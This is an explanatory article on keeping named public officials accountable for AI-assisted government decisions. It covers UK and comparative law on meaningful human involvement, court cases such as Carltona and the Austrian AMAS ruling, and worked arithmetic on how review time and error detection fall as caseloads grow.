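# Keeping a named official accountable for government AI decisions when review is costly and reviewers defer

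## What does it mean for an official to answer for an AI-assisted decision?

Public authorities use AI systems to help make decisions about individual people, such as whether to pay a benefit, which visa applications need a closer look, and which claims to investigate. In 2024, 70% of the UK government bodies in a National Audit Office survey were piloting AI or planning to use it, a figure that Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, quotes in *AI and Public Law* (2025). Governments that adopt these systems usually promise that a human will stay accountable for the results. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI*, for example, state that people, not AI systems, "remain responsible for decisions". An accountable official, in this broad sense, is a named public servant who must explain and answer for either a decision or the system that produced it.

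In an invented but ordinary case, a woman claims a disability benefit. Software reads her form and medical evidence and recommends refusal. A benefits officer opens the file, sees the recommendation above a short summary, agrees with it and signs. The woman receives a refusal letter and asks who made the decision and why.

The officer checked the recommendation before it took effect, which is called per-decision review. If the officer had disagreed and granted the benefit, that would have been an override. But the officer may have deferred, accepting the recommendation without looking hard enough to find out whether it was right. One cause of deference is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and overlook evidence against it. Review that approves outputs without improving outcomes is called ratification, or rubber-stamping.

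How much protection the signature gives depends on two rates. The error rate is the share of the software's outputs that are wrong before review, and the detection rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. If 5 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and officers catch 1 of the 5, the detection rate is 20%. In that case, 4 people in every 100 still get a wrong decision with an official's name on it, and the woman can't tell from her letter whether she is one of them.

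She can ask for an explanation, as English courts have long done. In an earlier lecture, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), Sales describes how English public law developed without a concept of the state as a legal actor. Judges instead controlled individual administrators, who had to explain their decisions to the courts. An opaque AI system makes that arrangement harder to maintain, because officials may be unable to explain its output when someone challenges the decision. The benefits officer could truthfully say "I read the summary and agreed with it" without knowing why the software produced its output.

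### Three people who could be the "accountable human"

The obvious person to answer for the decision is the officer who approved the case. The officer saw the claim, or at least a summary of it, had the power to change the result, and can say which evidence seemed decisive. But the officer can't change how the software weighs medical reports or decide how many files arrive each morning.

Somebody more senior chose to use the software and set the rules for its use. This system owner can change the settings, order an audit or switch the thing off, and probably never saw the woman's claim. Making this person answer for how the system performs across all its cases is system-level accountability. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Adoption of AI in the public sector* places responsibility for machine-assisted decisions on existing business owners and accountable decision makers, and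 expressly not on information technology specialists. They must understand both what goes into the technology and what comes out. (Australian policy now also names accountable officials and use case owners.)

The minister or agency head also answers for the decision, publicly, to Parliament, its committees and the press. The minister has not seen the claim and probably has not seen the software either. But only someone at this level can be made to defend the policy of using the software at all. Under the Australian guidance, the bodies that govern AI should therefore have a reporting route to the head of the agency.

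A policy can satisfy one of these meanings and fail another. Suppose the department requires an officer to approve every refusal but gives nobody the job of tracking results. Now suppose the software misreads one type of medical report and wrongly recommends refusal for everyone who submits it. The several hundred affected files are split among several dozen officers. Each officer answers for a handful of refusals that looked reasonable one at a time, and is badly placed to see the pattern. Sales makes the related point that bias in an opaque system may be very hard to detect until the system has produced enough decisions for a pattern to show.

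Under the reverse policy, the software issues refusals by itself, and a named director publishes its error rate every month and must explain any rise. The director may well find the misread medical reports within weeks. But if the woman asks who considered her claim, an honest official would have to tell her that nobody did.

The minister remains accountable to Parliament under either policy. A government's promise that "ministers will remain accountable" may therefore be true, but it doesn't show whether anyone read the file or measured the errors.

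Official guidance often fails to separate these meanings. The Scottish principles state that using AI does not reduce public servants' responsibility for the decisions "made by your service", which sounds like the system owner's duty. They also call for meaningful human review where AI could affect individuals, which is an approver's job. A team could carry out one of these duties well and neglect the other.

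When a department buys its software, the system owner may have to answer for a product that only the supplier can repair. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), objected that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often worse placed to identify risks or prevent harm. The system owner is still a reasonable choice of accountable official, because they can refuse to buy the product or stop using it, but they also need contractual powers over the supplier.

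### The Carltona principle

In UK law, a decision that an official takes on a minister's behalf is the minister's own decision, and the minister answers for it in Parliament. Lawyers call this the Carltona principle, after *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1943. An official had requisitioned a company's factory in the Commissioners' name. The company objected, among other things, that the people given the power by law had never considered the matter themselves, but it lost.

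A person who delegates a power hands it to someone else, and ordinarily has to keep enough control for the decision to remain recognisably their own. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that a minister's official acts as the minister's "alter ego", or other self, rather than as a delegate, so in law there is no second decision-maker for the minister to supervise.

Large administrations could hardly work otherwise. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, observed that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants* reproduces this passage and his example of the thousands of requisitions that individual ministries had made. A modern benefits department has the same problem on a larger scale. Greene held that the minister still answers to Parliament, including for giving important work to an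 official too junior to do it competently. So even in 1943, ministers answered partly for how they delegated decisions.

The principle has limits. In *R v Adams* (2020), summarised in the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*, the Supreme Court held that an order for detention in Northern Ireland was invalid because the Secretary of State had not considered it personally. The court read the 1972 legislation as requiring personal consideration. Daly, in *Escape from Carltona?*, connects the result to Greene's reasoning, because the argument from volume is much weaker when the decisions are few enough for a minister to take in person. Administrative Law Matters' *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law* notes that the principle also operates in Australia and Canada, where a legislature can likewise displace it by requiring the minister to act personally.

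Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and head of the UK Civil Service, restated the doctrine in a lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November 2026, *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*. She said the 1943 case established that there is "no distinction between the decisions of officials and Ministers". She added that civil servants have no legal personality separate from the minister, and that this remains the core principle under which the Civil Service operates. Her summary of the law is slightly too broad, given *Adams*. The doctrine also fits poorly with a promise that a *named* official will answer for each AI-assisted decision, because Carltona moves responsibility upwards, away from the person who signed. A department that wants the benefits officer or the software's owner to answer by name has to create that duty some other way.

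In *Constitutional reflections on the Cabinet Secretary's Annual Lecture*, Monaghan (2026) reports that Romeo named AI and depressed public service productivity among five pressures that had created a "burning platform" for reform. Romeo strongly committed to "ethical and transparent deployment of AI with appropriate guardrails". Monaghan found the lecture more diagnostic than prescriptive, and reports that other commentators wanted to know the details of the reforms and who would be responsible for managing them. He also questions the word "only" in her claim that the legitimacy of an impartial Civil Service "can come only from its effectiveness", because legality may contribute too. The woman with the refused claim might agree, because even a fast and usually accurate department has wronged her if nobody with the power to decide her claim decided it.

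There is a decent argument that Carltona should cover software. Greene reasoned that ministers had too many decisions to make them all personally, and departments automate for the same reason. As Daly points out, courts have already extended the principle beyond ministers, for example to the police, for the sake of good administration. But Greene's official was a person whom the minister could question, retrain or dismiss, and whose competence for the work the minister could judge. It's not obvious what it would mean for software to be a minister's other self.

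Sales says nobody can assume that a minister's authority extends to an automated system merely because it extends to authorised officials, or that a statutory power to delegate to a human permits "delegation" to a machine. Legislators often did not have automation in mind when they wrote the statutes. Sales is a senior judge, but he gave this warning in a lecture to government lawyers, so it does not bind any court. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, Butler asks more broadly whether the rule against delegation still suits algorithmic decisions. The rule took shape in the 1940s to keep discretion with accountable decision-makers, but it has since come to allow a great deal of delegation.

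The uncertainty gives the department a legal reason to keep an officer's signature on decisions, even if the officer catches no errors. Under Carltona, an officer's refusal of the woman's claim counts as the minister's, but without an officer the department may have no legal power to refuse her. A purely token signature may still fail in court, where the issue would be meaningful human involvement, which means whether a person took a real part in the decision or only signed it.

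### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and policymakers describe a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in a case, produces an output and moves to the next. Someone *in the loop* approves each case before it takes effect. Someone *on the loop* lets the system's decisions take effect, but watches them and steps in when something looks wrong. Someone *over the loop* sets the system's goals and reviews its overall results, but does not review individual cases.

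In the benefits office, an officer who signs every refusal is in the loop. An officer who watches refusals on a screen as the software issues them, and can recall any that look odd, is on the loop. This second arrangement usually leads to selective review, in which a person checks only some cases, chosen by risk, by the system's confidence or at random. The director who reads the monthly error rate is over the loop.

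Sales, who discussed these arrangements in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023) and again in 2025, argues that it matters legally whether a human is in the loop, over it or out of it. With a human in the loop, AI assists a person who actively makes the decision, and the department's power to decide this way may not be a significant issue. If the human is over the loop or out of it, the nature of the decision-making has arguably changed, and the department has to ask whether the law allows it to decide this way.

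An official can be in the loop, though, without doing much. The Joint Committee on Human Rights made this point in September 2026, in a passage that Crick (2026) discusses in *Human rights in the loop*. The committee considers the mere presence of a human insufficient, and says the reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government chief scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds an engineering condition that the reviewer must have real permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. An officer with two hundred files to clear by five o'clock is in the loop on the organisation chart but in practice is on the loop at best, opening the few files that look strange and signing the rest.

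### Where the time goes

Reducing officers' time is also how automation saves money. Sales lists efficiency first among the benefits of automation, saying that it speeds up decisions and cuts labour costs, which he calls "a powerful incentive in an era of stretched public resources". In a benefits office, labour costs mostly pay for the time officers spend on claims.

In an invented example, an officer working without software needs 40 minutes to decide a claim, and so decides ten in a 400-minute working day. With the software, reading the summary and signing takes two minutes, so the officer can decide two hundred a day. But to answer for a refusal, the officer must be able to explain it and must have had a fair chance of noticing that it was wrong. That requires going back to the medical evidence. If this takes 30 minutes per claim, the officer can decide only thirteen a day.

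Automation saves money by taking people's time out of each case, and accountability for each case puts time back in.

AI conflicts with accountability only in some respects. Software may be worth having even at thirteen claims a day, because it can apply rules more consistently than a group of officers, and Sales says well-built systems also leave a good audit trail. Software that points to the exact paragraph of the medical report on which a refusal rests might also cut the check from 30 minutes to ten, provided it hasn't missed the paragraph that matters. Even then, the officer decides forty claims a day, a fifth of what the two-minute signature allowed.

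A department that assigns each officer two hundred claims a day gives them about two minutes to review each one. A policy that makes the officer fully accountable for every refusal does not give them any more time.

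## When does the law require a person to decide, and what must that person do?

Many data protection laws give claimants special protections when a decision rests solely on automated processing. Those protections don't apply if an officer takes part, because the officer is supposed to protect the claimant. An officer who signs two hundred refusals a day can therefore change a claimant's legal rights just by signing.

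The UK draws this line in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, its main data protection law, which still carries its European title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, headed *Automated decision-making*, replaced the old Article 22 with these articles, which have applied since 5 February 2026. The matching provisions for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), came fully into force on the same day.

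### What counts as taking part

Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if it was taken with "no meaningful human involvement". The rules cover only significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Refusing a disability benefit qualifies, so in the invented case of the woman and the benefits office, whether the rules apply depends on what the officer did.

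Parliament did not define "meaningful", but it required anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using software to evaluate personal characteristics such as health, economic situation or reliability. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that profiling is, strictly speaking, the stage before a decision.

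Suppose the software scores the woman's fitness for work, and the officer refuses every claim above a certain score. The score has in effect decided the claim, even though the officer signs afterwards. If the officer instead reads the medical reports, telephones the woman and treats the score as one piece of evidence, there is a much stronger case that the officer was meaningfully involved. Most real arrangements probably fall between these two, and the Act sets no threshold.

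Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State can make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, specifying kinds of case that do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to decide whether a two-minute check counts. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), consulted on draft guidance about the new articles between 31 March and 29 May.

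### Four safeguards, and where they stop

When nobody took a meaningful part in a significant decision, Article 22C requires the organisation to have safeguards in place that give the person affected information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

None of these safeguards applies once an officer is meaningfully involved. That makes sense for the right to bring in a human, which adds little when a human has already considered the claim, but it makes less sense for the right to information. Knowing that software recommended refusal is as useful to the woman when an officer agreed with it as when nobody looked. Samiul Huq (2026) notes in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards fall away "even where AI materially influences the outcome". Article 22C then gives her nothing, though she keeps her general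 data protection rights and may still have a right of appeal under benefits law.

A token signature puts the department in the worst legal position. The department pays for the officer's two minutes, but the decision still counts as solely automated, so it owes the woman all four safeguards. If its managers thought the signature was enough, they probably haven't provided those safeguards. In practice the department may face no consequences, because the woman would have to find out how the officer worked before she could complain, and that information isn't in her letter.

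### How the rules change what agencies do

The old UK rule banned organisations from making significant decisions solely by machine, with narrow exceptions for cases where a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. An agency that fitted none of these exceptions could avoid the ban by involving an officer in the decision. The officer had to do more than sign, but the agency had little reason to want much more. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change from this rule as a move to a more permissive framework built on safeguards, which does not apply to decisions made before it started.

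For ordinary personal data, most of the legal reward for having an officer review each case has gone. An agency can now automate the whole decision if it has a lawful basis for using the data and offers the four safeguards. Staff then have to step in only when somebody uses the right to human intervention, so a manager who is short of staff has a good reason to remove the reviewers.

If the reviewers were only approving the software's output, the public loses little from that and gains four explicit rights. But if they were catching errors, correcting those errors now depends on the affected people noticing them and complaining. People who are ill, or who struggle with official letters, are probably the least likely to do so.

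The older incentive to keep a person in the process remains for sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or religious belief, because the stricter rules still apply to it, as the National Law Review notes. Article 22B bars a solely automated decision that uses any such data unless it meets one of two conditions. Either the decision rests entirely on data that the person has explicitly agreed to let the organisation use, or a contract or the law provides for the decision and there is a substantial public interest in using the data. A disability claim depends on medical evidence, so the benefits office still has this incentive.

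Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 also offers an unusual answer to the Carltona problem by letting a computer make benefit decisions on the Secretary of State's behalf if an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament passed the Act long before departments used machine learning, and section 2 doesn't settle whether a particular use of health data is lawful. But it shows that a statute can assign responsibility to whoever runs the system without requiring anyone to sign each decision.

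### What an Austrian court accepted as real involvement

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, spent years in court over whether its advisers, rather than a system called AMAS, were really making decisions. A 2023 judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (*Ro 2021/04/0010-11*), describes the system, which the AMS began developing in 2016 and planned to make compulsory for advisers from January 2021.

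The software estimated how likely a jobseeker was to be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used ten kinds of information:

- age group, gender and country group;
- education, occupational group and previous career;
- health impairments and caring duties;
- the regional labour market, and how long the AMS had been handling the case.

It used the result to place each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the middle group got intensive support across all services. Those in the low group could use 90–95% of the support measures but not the expensive specialist training. The software took no account of motivation, debt, addiction or housing, and it recorded education at only three levels.

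The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. It argued that the processing had no adequate legal basis and that advisers might routinely adopt the score because the AMS had shortened their consultations. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. In its view, the advisers had the final say, and whether they might misuse the score in practice was a separate matter from whether the system was lawful.

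The Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected that reasoning in December 2023. Two weeks earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had decided a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. Banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank's response depended decisively on it. Otherwise, organisations could avoid the rules by having one body produce the score and another formally decide.

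The Austrian judges applied this to AMAS. An adviser's final say did not by itself take the system outside Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which still contains the general ban. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely solely on the score, but the score could still determine a jobseeker's group. The judges sent the case back because the lower court had not established how advisers would use the score or how much weight they would give other factors.

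On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again, this time on fuller findings. As PPC Land reports them, the court counted these controls:

- An adviser always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing their prospects.
- Training covered the factors that the software missed, and advisers had not only the power but a duty to depart from a score they thought was wrong.
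- The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction.
- Advisers could see an explanation of the classification and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible.
- Offices tracked how often advisers changed scores, so that managers could step in if someone was accepting them routinely.
- Advisers recorded disagreements with jobseekers, and an ombudsman in each office handled complaints.

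The officer with two minutes per claim would fail the first item on this list, because an interview alone takes longer than that. The adviser also had information that the software lacked, which gave them a reason to disagree with it. A benefits officer who reads only the software's own summary has very little basis for disagreeing.

Still, most of these controls are steps the AMS took, and they don't show what advisers did. The court found "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, and a good deal of experimental evidence supports this. Tracking the corrections is the control that could have settled the disagreement. A very low correction rate would not have proved that advisers were deferring, since the scores might have been good,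 but it would have given managers a reason to check.

The AMS never went ahead with the full-scale, compulsory launch of the tool. VOL.AT reported after the ruling that the AMS had deleted the data and would not revive the project. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says that the decision supports the tool's "continued use". The decision does allow the tool legally, but the phrase wrongly implies that the AMS still uses it. Eurofound also notes that the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

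UK courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, which came after Brexit. They may reach a similar result because Article 22A makes the extent of profiling part of the test.

### The duty to find out whether the system works

Huq argues that even if the benefits officer passes the test and the Article 22C safeguards do not apply, English public law still imposes an older duty to make reasonable inquiries before deciding. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty, after a 1976 House of Lords case.

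Tameside council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

Lord Diplock examined whether the minister had asked himself the correct question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The correct question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister had not informed himself adequately, because he knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could carry out a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

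Huq applies the same two steps to software. He argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The authority needs to know whether the system assesses what the statute requires the authority to decide, and how often the system is wrong.

In the benefits office, the statute might require the department to decide whether the woman can walk 50 metres safely, while the software might predict whether past officers would have refused a similar claim. That prediction could be very accurate without establishing whether she can walk that far safely, especially if past officers were too harsh. A 5% error rate across all claims could also hide a 30% rate among people with one uncommon condition, and an officer who knew this would read those people's files differently.

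No individual officer could measure any of this while handling cases. But the public authority is legally responsible for the decision, so the system's owner could presumably test the software and give the results to everyone who relies on it. On this reading, a department that never measured its software's error rate could have a legal problem even with refusals that its officers reviewed carefully. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns English councils that they may be in difficulty if they can't explain the origin, relevance or quality of the data behind a decision.

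The courts have not made the duty easy to enforce. As Huq explains, the *Plantagenet Alliance* case established that the choice of what inquiries to make is mainly the authority's. Even if more inquiries would have been sensible, a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed, which is a version of the *Wednesbury* unreasonableness standard. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

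Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, thinks this is too lenient for AI. According to Huq, Craig argues that the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and doubts that *Wednesbury* is enough. Craig would instead have courts review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests.

Huq replies that the existing standard is sufficient. What an authority needs to know depends on the circumstances, and if it relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become central to a rational decision. In that case, an authority without that information would fail the existing standard.

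Huq's route is easier for a judge to take because it needs no new standard of review, but it is weaker against departments that made some inquiries, but poor ones. Suppose the benefits office asked its supplier for an accuracy figure, received "95%" and never asked which claimants the test had covered. A reasonable authority might have been satisfied with that, so a court could well uphold the refusal under *Wednesbury*. Craig's approach would make the refusal harder to defend. It seems the better approach for such cases, which are probably common because software buyers often have little evidence except the supplier's own tests.

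Huq proposes how judges should extend an established duty, but he does not report that they have done so. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) likewise found principles that could cover an official who defers to a machine, but courts had not yet applied them that way.

### A person for each case or a person for each system

Governments have written dozens of policies on human oversight of algorithms (the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41), and the policies differ over what the human is supposed to oversee. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight. US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, and Canadian federal departments follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making.

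| Rule | A person for each case? | A person for each system? |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22C | Not for ordinary data; for sensitive data, yes unless an exception applies | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only for remote biometric identification | Yes |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No, though people should be able to get human review on appeal where appropriate | Yes |
| Canada's Directive | Yes, at the two higher impact levels | Yes |

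Article 14 mainly regulates design. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

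None of these rules specifies how many files those people must open in a benefits office. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, is the only use for which the Act requires a check of every result. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them this year. For benefits systems and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, they now start on 2 December 2027.

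The American memorandum applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They do not have to involve a person in every decision. Someone harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

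A system can be high-impact under the memorandum whether or not a person oversees its decisions. A US agency therefore can't avoid the required testing and monitoring by adding a reviewer, so the memorandum doesn't create the incentive for token human involvement that the old UK rule did.

Canada's Directive also covers software that only assists an official. Departments complete a questionnaire that places each system on one of four impact levels. At levels one and two, where effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels three and four, a human must make the final decision. At every level, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another person the department head names, is responsible for meeting the Directive's requirements, which include monitoring the system's results.

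Canada comes closest to requiring both kinds of accountability, and it makes an identifiable senior official responsible for the system. It sets no minimum time for the human who makes the final decision, so an officer with two minutes per file could satisfy the wording of the level-four requirement, if not its purpose.

The UK may yet write its own rule for public bodies. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, has included a project on public-sector automated decisions in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* reports that the commission will examine whether new legislation is needed. Government and Parliament would still have to approve any recommendations.

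Huq's proposal depends on judicial review, which the commission has said is "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions. Before a judge could consider whether the department had inquired enough into its software, the woman whose claim was refused would have to learn that software was involved, bring a case and get the department's test results, if it had any.

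## How does the cost of review grow with the number of decisions?

Laws that require a person to take part in decisions rarely specify how long that person must spend on each one. Managers in effect set that time when they decide how many reviewers to employ and how many cases to send them. A hypothetical agency can illustrate the arithmetic. It decides 1 million claims a year, and its officials each spend 1,500 hours a year on casework.

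Without software, an official takes 30 minutes to decide a claim. A year's claims take 500,000 hours, which is full-time work for 333 officials. The agency then buys an AI system that reads each file and drafts a decision. Checking a draft properly takes an official 10 minutes, so reviewing all the drafts takes about 167,000 hours, which is full-time work for 111 officials.

The agency now needs a third of the staff, and a faster system can't reduce that further. The official still needs 10 minutes to check each draft, whether the system writes it in a minute or a millisecond. Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time.

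Ten minutes is also an optimistic estimate. In the earlier disability example, a proper check took so long that an officer using the software could decide only about a third more claims than one without it.

Now suppose the agency's budget covers 50 reviewers instead of 111. They have 75,000 hours between them, or 4.5 minutes per case. If the number of claims doubles to 2 million, each case gets 2.25 minutes. An official must still approve every decision and is still named on every letter, but has less than a quarter of the time that a proper check takes.

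The same 50 people could give a full ten-minute check to 450,000 of the original million claims. A rule that makes them approve all million claims prevents this, because it spreads their time evenly over claims that need a full check and claims that don't.

### Why nobody notices when review gets thinner

Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the general condition that the number of items multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. If it does, reviewers either skip some items or check each one less thoroughly. An agency can get through a bad month with overtime, but Naito argues that if the load stays above capacity, review becomes nominal, meaning that it continues but reviewers no longer examine much.

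The argument holds only if people remain accountable for errors, the supply of reviewers grows slowly, and anyone can submit. It also applies only where no mechanical test can establish that an output is right. If the software just added up a claimant's weekly income, a second program could check the sum and nobody would need to read the file.

An overloaded agency could keep its checks thorough and let a queue build up. Naito shows that a firm cap on reviewers' hours protects the depth of each review, but that the backlog grows without limit if work keeps arriving faster than reviewers can complete it within the cap. Claimants notice a backlog and complain to their members of parliament, but they can't see that an official spent two minutes on a file instead of ten. A manager under pressure therefore has a strong reason to let the checks get shorter.

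The agency's own statistics may not show it either. Suppose 5% of the drafts are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors when they spend ten minutes on each draft, 30% when they spend 4.5 minutes and 15% when they spend 2.25 minutes. These detection rates are invented, but detection is likely to decline as review time falls.

| Claims a year | Minutes per case | Wrong drafts | Errors caught | Errors missed |
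|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 million | 4.5 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| 2 million | 2.25 | 100,000 | 15,000 | 85,000 |

When claims double, the number of corrections stays at 15,000 while the number of missed errors more than doubles. A director who saw only the corrections would think that the software's error rate had halved. Naito argues more generally that institutions respond to the errors they observe, which are only the ones reviewers caught.

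Some evidence suggests that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Granting saves a hurried examiner work because a rejection needs reasons. Since benefits officers save work by agreeing with the software's draft, rushing their reviews would probably favour whatever it recommended.

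If the load keeps growing by a fixed percentage, hiring more reviewers only delays the overload. Naito calculates that at 30% growth a year, doubling a fixed number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate does more, because it roughly doubles whatever time remains. If the invented agency hired all 111 reviewers and its claims then grew by 30% a year, after a little over four years it would need 333 officials, as many as it employed before it bought the software.

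Naito has not calibrated the model on any real institution, and 30% is only an illustration. Benefit claims can't compound forever, because only a limited number of people might qualify and most of them claim a given benefit once. Appeals, complaints and requests for information can grow much further, since one person can send dozens.

A second AI system could check the first. Naito objects that an accountable person would then have to verify the checker or else certify something nobody had reviewed. This is true, but testing a checker on a few thousand cases takes far less time than reading a million files. The objection is therefore much stronger against a promise that a person reviews every decision than against a promise that a person answers for the system.

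### What governments have measured

Official figures on review time are scarce. The National Audit Office's *government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity* reports that UK departments know the total cost of running their services, but that some lack a detailed understanding of where costs are high. An agency without that understanding probably doesn't know what one review costs. Yet the UK expects annual efficiency savings of £45 billion from digital transformation and AI, according to Dunton (2026) in *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’*.

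The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives more specific figures for two tools that the department tried in deciding asylum claims between May and December 2024. One summarises the transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Decision-makers who had the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. That implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49, so they could review roughly one and a half times as many transcripts in the same time. The other tool searches for policy information about the countries that people have fled, and it saved 37 minutes a case. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, a Home Office minister, Norris (2026), repeated both figures.

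The 23-minute saving doesn't include the time technical specialists spent checking the summaries, because it comes from logs that the decision-makers kept. The specialists checked every summary for accuracy before any decision-maker saw one, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. If a specialist took 23 minutes to check a summary against a 50-page transcript, which isn't implausible, the saving on that task would be gone. If the department dropped the check to save money, faulty summaries would reach the people deciding the claims. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page cites the specialists' check under the heading of error rates, so the check seems to be an important part of the government's case for the tool.

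The summary also had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said they saved little time because of this. Anyone who doubted a sentence in the summary had to search the whole transcript for the passage it was based on.

The Home Office also compared a sample of decisions from each group and found similar quality. The pilot was small, with 334 logged cases in the group that had summaries and 95 in the comparison group, and the department chose the offices because they were available. It acknowledged that it needed a larger sample to judge value for money. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, argues that the time savings may reduce accuracy and weaken legal safeguards, and that human verification often increases workload. We can't tell from the pilots whether total workload rose, because they don't include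 a figure for the specialists' time.

AI can save little time on some public work. Departments with the largest frontline roles report the smallest time savings from AI, according to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*. A work coach in a job centre, for example, still has to meet clients in person, one after another.

According to official figures in MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025), the government's Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a water industry consultation into themes for £240, and experts checked the results in 22 hours. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. They must have checked the sorting in some broader way, which is reasonable for a consultation, where one misfiled response changes very little, but would not be for 50,000 benefit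 claims. Even this light check probably cost more than the sorting, since 22 hours at £30 an hour comes to £660.

### When is a review worth its cost?

An agency that knew how often its software was wrong could estimate whether reviewing each case did more good than harm. The net value of reviewing one case is

e·d·L − (1 − e)·f·M − c

The first term is the loss that review prevents, which is the error rate *e* times the detection rate *d* times *L*, the loss from an uncaught error. The second term is the harm reviewers do by overriding correct outputs. They override a share *f* of these outputs, and each wrong override causes a loss *M*. The last term, *c*, is the cost of the review.

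Suppose reviewers in the invented agency catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct drafts. Either kind of mistake costs £1,000. A review takes ten minutes of an official's time at £30 an hour, so it costs £5.

| Per million claims | 5% of drafts wrong | 0.5% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Correct drafts that reviewers spoil | 19,000 | 19,900 |
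| Wrong decisions after review | 39,000 | 21,900 |
| Net value of reviewing one case | +£6.00 | −£21.90 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both columns, but with the better software they have a tenth as many errors to find and slightly more correct drafts that they could wrongly change. Review is worth its cost only when more than about 4% of drafts are wrong.

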